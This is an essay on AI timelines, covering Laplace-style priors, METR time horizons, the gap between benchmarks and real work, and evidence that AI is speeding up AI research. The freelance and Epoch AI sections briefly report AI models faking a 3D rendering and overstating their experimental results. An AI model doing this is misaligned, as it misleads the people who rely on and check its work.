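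The method treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson starts with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1 / (*n* + 2). With 64 years of failure by 2020, this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the rule also has absurd consequences. It implies that the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years.

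Davidson corrects this by choosing a more sensible chance for the first year, *p*. After *n* years of failure, the chance in the next year is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

To choose *p*, he looked at other things people have tried to achieve. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, but he allowed for the list leaving out failures. A typical famous mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Technologies that transform work and society have appeared so rarely that he thought the annual chance for AGI should be below 1 in 130. His best guess was 1 in 300, and he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

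By the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure. With *p* = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/370, or about 0.27%. That chance falls slightly with each further year of failure, and the total over ten years is about 2.6%.

| Chance in the first year (*p*) | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
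| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

These chances are low mainly because *p* was set low at the start. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A person who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 300 years shouldn't be very surprised that it has taken more than 70. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't be built soon.

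The simple model treats each year as a single attempt at AGI, which may be unrealistic because AGI probably requires many steps. Davidson tested versions in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. The chance of success was much lower in the first few decades, but after that it came within a factor of two of the simple model's. Someone who doesn't know how many steps have been completed can't rule out that only one remains.

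What counts as an attempt matters more. A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also treated each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as an attempt. He assumed that this total grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field, but in AI it had been growing by about 11%. Each year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years, so the past 70 years count as about 174 and the next ten as about 25. This adds past failures as well as future attempts, but the chance of AGI over the next ten years still roughly doubles, to 5%.

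Counting computation raises the chance of AGI further. Davidson treated each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as an attempt. Under his central assumptions, each doubling of that computation counts as a little over three ordinary years of research. If the largest training run grows 3.6 times a year, which is the part of Crox's 10.7 that comes from hardware and spending, it doubles about 18 times in ten years. A decade then counts as about 61 ordinary years of research, and the chance of AGI rises to about 10%. Growth has also been faster than Davidson expected. At 3.6 times a year, training runs grew as much in six years as his cautious assumption allowed by 2036.

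In 2021, Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers and 15% when he counted computation. He combined these, allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got 8%. He also considered ignoring failures to build AGI before about 2000, because computers were then too weak for those failures to be much evidence. With an optimistic choice of *p*, this raised the estimate based on computation to 28%.

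The method's most serious weakness is that the person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do. When Davidson wrote, he thought this ignorance made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By the end of 2026, it more likely makes them too low. A person who came out of isolation now and learned that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and could work out the rules of unfamiliar games would surely raise their estimate.

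Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to move someone from these estimates to a short timeline. The invented forecast with a median of 2031 gives about a two-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2036. To get there from 2.6%, the person would need evidence about 74 times as probable if AGI comes by then as if it doesn't. From 10%, the evidence would need to be about 18 times as probable. Either way, a short timeline depends heavily on how strongly AI's recent achievements suggest that AGI is near. A forecaster who starts from one of these estimates has already allowed for seventy years without AGI, so lowering the result again for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

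## Whether benchmarks hide the difficulty of real work

Most of AI's recent achievements, including the proofs and the games, came in work where a computer can check the result. If building AGI involves a lot of hidden difficulty, AI should do much worse on messy work, where instructions are vague and nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, and the gap should persist or grow as AI improves. If AI instead reaches the same level on messy work after a fairly constant delay, hidden difficulty is a reason to move a forecast later by about that delay, but not by much more.

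### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements on clean tasks come from METR. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

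A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, but its success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons are much shorter when more reliability is required. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

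METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster growth since 2023, with a doubling time of a little over four months.

The measurements have also become less precise. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so it had to estimate the rest. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

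Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

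METR chose tasks that come with clear instructions, can be scored automatically, and require no prior knowledge of the project. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than an employee familiar with the work. It has found that agents do worse on the messier tasks in its collection. In an August experiment, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix real problems in software projects. The fixes passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts, they found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

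Developers' training methods may widen this gap. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) points out that AI companies can train their models on any task that can be scored automatically. To make an automatically scored test that doesn't overstate AI's abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies have, which is hard.

### METR's November update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a working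 year in about 20 months, which is why forecasters who extrapolate the trend tend to have short timelines. Most of the human completion times for the new set of tasks are estimates.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design a new test of AI that METR's researchers could use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are getting better at designing tests. Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast AI is improving at them.

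### Naam's comparison

The day after METR's update, the author and investor Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons like these greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how AI performs on their own employees' tasks. At 80% success, the horizons that benchmarks imply were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

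Naam also compared the companies' figures with the best AI available on September 1, which gave ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. He put that AI's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the ratios gives horizons at work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal gives Naam's figure for OpenAI as an "adjusted" 16 minutes.

The larger ratios deserve less weight because they compare the best AI anywhere with whatever each company's staff were using. The 26.7-hour horizon is also well beyond the point at which METR called its own measurements unreliable. Naam estimated it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rather than taking it from METR.

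A rough check that doesn't use the index supports the ratio of 33. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours. For the OpenAI side, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's figures for how often agents complete research tasks without help. The last two rows of this table come from drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates.

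| OpenAI's agents on researchers' tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 80% success, seven hours is about 27 times as long as 16 minutes, close to Naam's ratio. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where 40 hours is about 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes. The 80% figures are also less reliable, since they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

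### Whether the figures are comparable

OpenAI and METR measure success differently. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out cases where the outcome was unclear. The task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a researcher to step in at least once. The figures in the table count only unassisted successes, so in that respect they match METR's.

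A bigger problem is that the two organisations are probably timing different people. METR times outsiders, but the natural comparison for a task at OpenAI is a researcher who already knows the code. If the researcher would need a fifth of the time, a task that METR counts as five hours would count as one hour at OpenAI, and an equally capable AI would have a horizon five times shorter there.

Real requests can also be impossible, or so badly explained that nobody could carry them out, a point critics raised with Naam. If a fifth of the requests at OpenAI were like this, the October figures would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the rest, instead of 16. That correction alone reduces the ratio of 33 by less than a factor of three. Combined with a fivefold difference in how the two organisations time people, it would reduce the ratio to between two and three. Both corrections are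 guesses, and neither is clearly too small or too large.

Other differences make OpenAI's agents look better than they are. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they presumably keep many of the tasks they expect an agent to botch. An AI judge may also miss faults that a colleague would notice.

The critics also told Naam that the index might be the wrong measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies. The second objection would matter a lot if true, because only one developer has to succeed for AGI to arrive. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, the gap between benchmarks and work at OpenAI would still need an explanation, since the ratio of 33 compares the same models on both.

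Some of the gap is therefore an artefact of measurement, but knowledge of the project also matters in real work. An employee who takes one hour instead of five is faster because they have learned how the company's systems work, and an AGI would have to learn such things too. This is again the problem of continual learning, and METR's tasks mostly don't require this kind of learning.

The average also hides big differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Automated tests can check much of that code, so the lack of a checkable answer can't be the whole reason AI struggles at real work.

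### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that people have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected completed freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Most of the projects had taken the freelancer more than a working day. An agent gets the client's brief and files for each project, and its score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

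The Decoder reports that in July 2026, agents in the test had up to 24 hours for each project and could use more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D modelling program Blender. A second AI criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the agent then revised it. AI can't replace the human judges yet. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, and a judge had to open the 3D model to catch it.

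The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16% eight months later. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds that the best agent would succeed at a project rose about sevenfold in the first eight months and nearly fourfold in the next four or so. The tools around the models also improved, so better models may not explain all of the gains, and the latest jump depends on a single model.

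AI has improved very quickly on these projects even though no program can score them, and this is the best evidence against a large and lasting gap between benchmarks and real work. But the brief and files contain most of what a freelancer needs to know, so an agent can do well without understanding an organisation, remembering last month's decisions or working out what a colleague meant.

In METR's results, Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on clean tasks in February 2026. Nine months later, the best agent succeeded at 41% of freelance projects, which are often about that long. This loose comparison suggests that AI performance on freelance work probably lags by roughly nine months to a year, if it makes sense to compare software engineering with architecture and video at all.

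### Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. People graded the results by hand against the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. After an earlier, smaller trial, in which one researcher tried to get agents to do his work, Epoch AI had argued for choosing tasks that people really do and repeating the test regularly.

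The models often came fairly close to the standard, and two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This 17-point gap means that the benchmarks don't measure something that matters at work.

In research tasks, models failed mostly because of poor judgement. They reused existing ideas instead of finding new ones, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could make the other faults harder to fix, because an agent that can't recognise that its work is worse has no reason to improve it.

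These results are worse for AI than the freelance ones, but the standard is different. An employer who needs every part of a report to be right gets little from one that is 82% right, because somebody still has to find and fix the rest. If the average keeps rising, though, a model could quite suddenly go from meeting the standard on no tasks to meeting it on most. Epoch AI's study covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether this is about to happen.

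### A delay or a different kind of problem

The current gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is weak evidence about how hard AGI is. Developers train and test their systems on clean tasks first, so we would expect AI to do worse on real work whether its performance there lags by a year or real work contains problems that will take decades to solve. How the gap changes over time is much better evidence.

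If real work lags by a constant delay, the ratio between the two horizons stays the same while both grow. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, work at OpenAI would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks. We might expect a constant delay because companies keep building more realistic training exercises, so AI later learns to do on messier tasks what it can already do on clean ones. In METR's original paper, agents did worse on messy tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on clean ones. The quick rise on freelance projects also fits a constant delay.

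OpenAI's figures fit it less well. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow almost fourfold over the seven months from March to October. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by about half. Its implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third, so that gap roughly tripled. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than benchmarks would suggest. If that pace continued, AI would need about seven years, instead of 18 months, to do at OpenAI what it can already do on METR's tasks.

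Seven years is probably too pessimistic. Researchers delegated different types of task in October than in March, and if people hand over harder work as agents improve, the agents' progress will look slower than it is. The researchers may also have learned to delegate better, which would make progress look faster. A small change in the success rates would also change the 80% horizon a lot. But the pattern makes sense if agents are quickly learning to do harder tasks while still failing unpredictably at easy ones.

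Problems that benchmarks don't measure at all are most likely to occur in work that depends on judgement. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is hard to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. According to The Rundown AI, researchers at OpenAI still criticise their agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's contribution and Opus 5.5's progress on METR's design task suggest that AI's judgement is improving, though nobody has a good measure of how fast.

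The evidence gives some confidence in a delay of one to two years, and much less confidence that the gap keeps growing. A forecaster who extrapolated METR's horizons as if they described real work should therefore move every date at least a year later. Even a constant delay makes AGI much less likely in the next few years. Moving the invented forecast back by 18 months shifts its median only from the end of 2031 to the middle of 2033, but it cuts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 from 30% to 7.5%. The gap may also be growing, which is a reason to put more probability on much later dates.

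The same correction would be too large for a forecast that already uses evidence from real work. One example is the AI Futures Project's November forecast, where agents' unreliability and poor judgement should already have lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

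## Whether superintelligence is a further and harder step

People are proof that general intelligence is possible, and their brains give engineers a rough idea of how much computation it takes. Nobody has an example of superintelligence to study. AI has learned most of what it knows from people's writing, which can't show it how to surpass the best human experts. So someone could accept that AGI is near and still think complexity is a strong reason to doubt short timelines for ASI.

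In some fields, the step from competent to superhuman has been short. In June 2022 the best model could solve half of a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and less than five years later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Chess took longer. A program first played in human tournaments in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Both fields give a machine quick, clear feedback, which is missing from much of the work that an ASI would have to do better than anyone else.

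### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. One of his objections is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. This resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but Thorstad supports his objection with measurements.

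In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

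Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks will limit acceleration. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project instantly, but the other 20% takes as long as before. The project then goes only five times as fast, and a more intelligent AI can't improve on that unless it speeds up the remaining 20%. Building a chip factory and completing a long training run are hard to speed up by thinking.

These are good objections to indefinite acceleration, but weaker objections to ASI. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace after AGI, it may surpass the best human experts within a few years without any acceleration. The chip figures also show that rapid progress can continue for decades despite steep diminishing returns, as long as research effort grows fast enough.

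### Limits on experiments and data

Erdil thinks bottlenecks will probably prevent a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without many more chips. Erdil expects a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because real research is messy. Progress also requires real-world data and computing power for experiments, which would soon limit its pace if thinking became thousands of times cheaper. Many of the most important software innovations also seem to work only in very large systems, so researchers can't discover them with small experiments.

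In April 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while computing capacity no more than doubled. He didn't consider his arguments very strong, and thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if they failed.

Erdil finds it plausible that AI will eventually cause explosive growth, but only after it has automated much of the economy and can help build chips and gather data on an enormous scale. On this view, superintelligence is limited by how fast the physical world can change.

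### When research speeds itself up

AI research differs from other research because its product may be able to do the research. Researchers work to overcome hidden difficulties, so AI that can do AI research automates the work of overcoming them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

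That would make progress faster, but progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating, because the extra researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of the field's total research effort to date more than doubles the amount of AI work a developer gets from the same chips.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows one case above the threshold of *r* = 1 and one below it, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

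| Doubling of software efficiency | Above the threshold (*r* = 2) | Below the threshold (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 16 years |
| All five | 2.8 years | 31 years |

In the first case, the arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years, so some other limit would have to stop them. In the second, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The difference is smaller when *r* is near the threshold. Five doublings take just under four years if *r* is 1.25 and a little over seven if it is 0.8.

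Bloom and colleagues' measurements fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which implies an *r* of about 5. For the productivity of the whole American economy, *r* is about a third. So *r* can be far above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find, as they did for chips.

Nobody knows *r* for AI software. Erdil and two colleagues reviewed estimates for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The estimates were generally above 1, but they warned of serious problems with the methods. The figures for computer vision covered only ten years, and those for reinforcement learning only four. The computing power available for experiments also grew during those years, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from the extra computing power.

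Greenblatt's model shows how much experiments could matter. The model, which Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes software progress proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing power to the power of 0.45. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour speeds up progress by only 46%, and the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to about 1.8. With an *r* of 2, each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last, instead of 29% less. A shortage of experiments could therefore turn an explosion into fairly steady progress. However, better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would lower the threshold again unless the important experiments have to be large.

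### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

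Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public evidence, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The public models' scores alone don't clearly show a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that they could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

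METR saw much more than it could publish. Anthropic gave it data on each main stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

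Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the conclusion that matters most to Thorstad's and Erdil's arguments, but outsiders can't check it. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

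Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which may have given it a financial reason to seem fast. But Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for.

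Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress also depends on training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter about equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers' speed-up must by now be about tenfold. By her reasoning, diminishing returns are already severe, and AI has so far more than made up for them.

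### How forecasters got to 2027

Before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project had revised its forecasts more gradually. In April 2026, Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August his median was January 2030, but he still gave a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the April revision partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of work, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year.

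In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In it, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would need a speed-up of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, so the coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI really made programmers 1.2 times as fast, the coder would arrive only about a year later. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it from May 2028 to early 2030.

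In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI gave a 1.7-fold speed-up. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
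| Extend the trend in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

"Research taste" here means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The straight-line forecast gives 2027 even though it assumes only that AI's recent progress continues, with no further acceleration.

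The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them depend heavily on data from Anthropic. The last one also relies on a small and unusual set of simulation runs. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, but very few of them had such a large speed-up by November, and the February 2027 median comes from those few. When so few of a model's runs match the evidence, the model may be missing something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

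The forecast also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the reason for the November revision would then disappear.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but soon came to doubt them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute used for experiments. Greenblatt's model implies that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

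Tadepalli thinks something like this probably happened, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He later calculated that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Arguably, if AI is the reason for the extra chips, some of the acceleration they produce should still be attributed to AI. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because better models may speed up research further at little extra cost, whereas more experiments require a company to buy chips or take them from other work.

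Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the reported speed-up reached twelvefold in October. He had used a more cautious figure of seven in his explainer, but he now finds even that implausible. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who work seven times as fast make software progress about 2.9 times as fast, and cutting computing power for experiments by 91% would slow progress by the same factor. So if the figure of seven were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that computing power, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that the staff would reject both trades.

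OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades in a survey published in November. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply that the newer AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

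The survey may understate the effect because it compares new AI with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than with no AI. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Still, a modest answer about a concrete trade is easier to believe than a twelvefold speed-up reported with an emoji. A May survey by METR (2026) is another reason for caution. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

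Measures of activity have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That increase is far larger than the doubling in progress that METR found, as we would expect if other parts of research were limiting progress. OpenAI, which aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, likewise expects overall progress to increase less than its counts of code and experiments.

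### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

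DeepMind's models then improved quickly. Tadepalli argues that if help from AI were now decisive, a laboratory with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind, but DeepMind largely caught up with its rivals. This is suggestive, though catching up may be easier than leading, and Google has a lot of computing power. The company's account has also changed. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains.

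Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with an important idea by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already had information about the human method.

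A single task can't show how good AI is at research in general, but the result is consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the best ideas. To replace those people, AI would need to become much better at finding such ideas, and the trend in coding is an uncertain guide to when that will happen.

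### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project thinks that a superhuman AI researcher could be followed within months by AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task. Tadepalli points out that this is the step people with longer timelines usually dispute. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it provides no evidence about how quickly superhuman research would lead to superhuman ability in everything else.

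Waiting for real-world data could slow the step from AGI to superintelligence. A machine can test a new training method in hours or days, but doctors may need to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment prevents heart disease. Running a company or negotiating a treaty provides few examples to learn from, and the results are hard to interpret. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than people would still have to wait for these results.

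A superhuman AI researcher might reduce the need for such data, since finding ways to learn from fewer examples is part of AI research. It could also learn more than people have from existing medical records and business histories. And AI doesn't have to be perfect to surpass the best human experts, because they face the same shortage of evidence. These are reasonable arguments for a short gap, but nobody can test them until such a researcher exists.

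Complexity is therefore a stronger reason to discount short timelines for ASI than for AGI. The extra discount should come from uncertainty about the gap between them. In the invented forecast, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If ASI always followed a year later, its median arrival date would be the end of 2032. If the gap were instead equally likely to be one year or ten, the chance of ASI by the end of 2031 would be 22%, and the median would move to the end of 2038.

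## How to weigh the arguments

An argument from complexity starts with a fact, such as a feature of the brain that AI lacks. The size of the discount depends on how surprising that fact would be if AGI were close. The examples below use invented numbers. "Near" means that AGI arrives within five years, and "far" means that it arrives later or never. The forecaster starts with even odds between the two.

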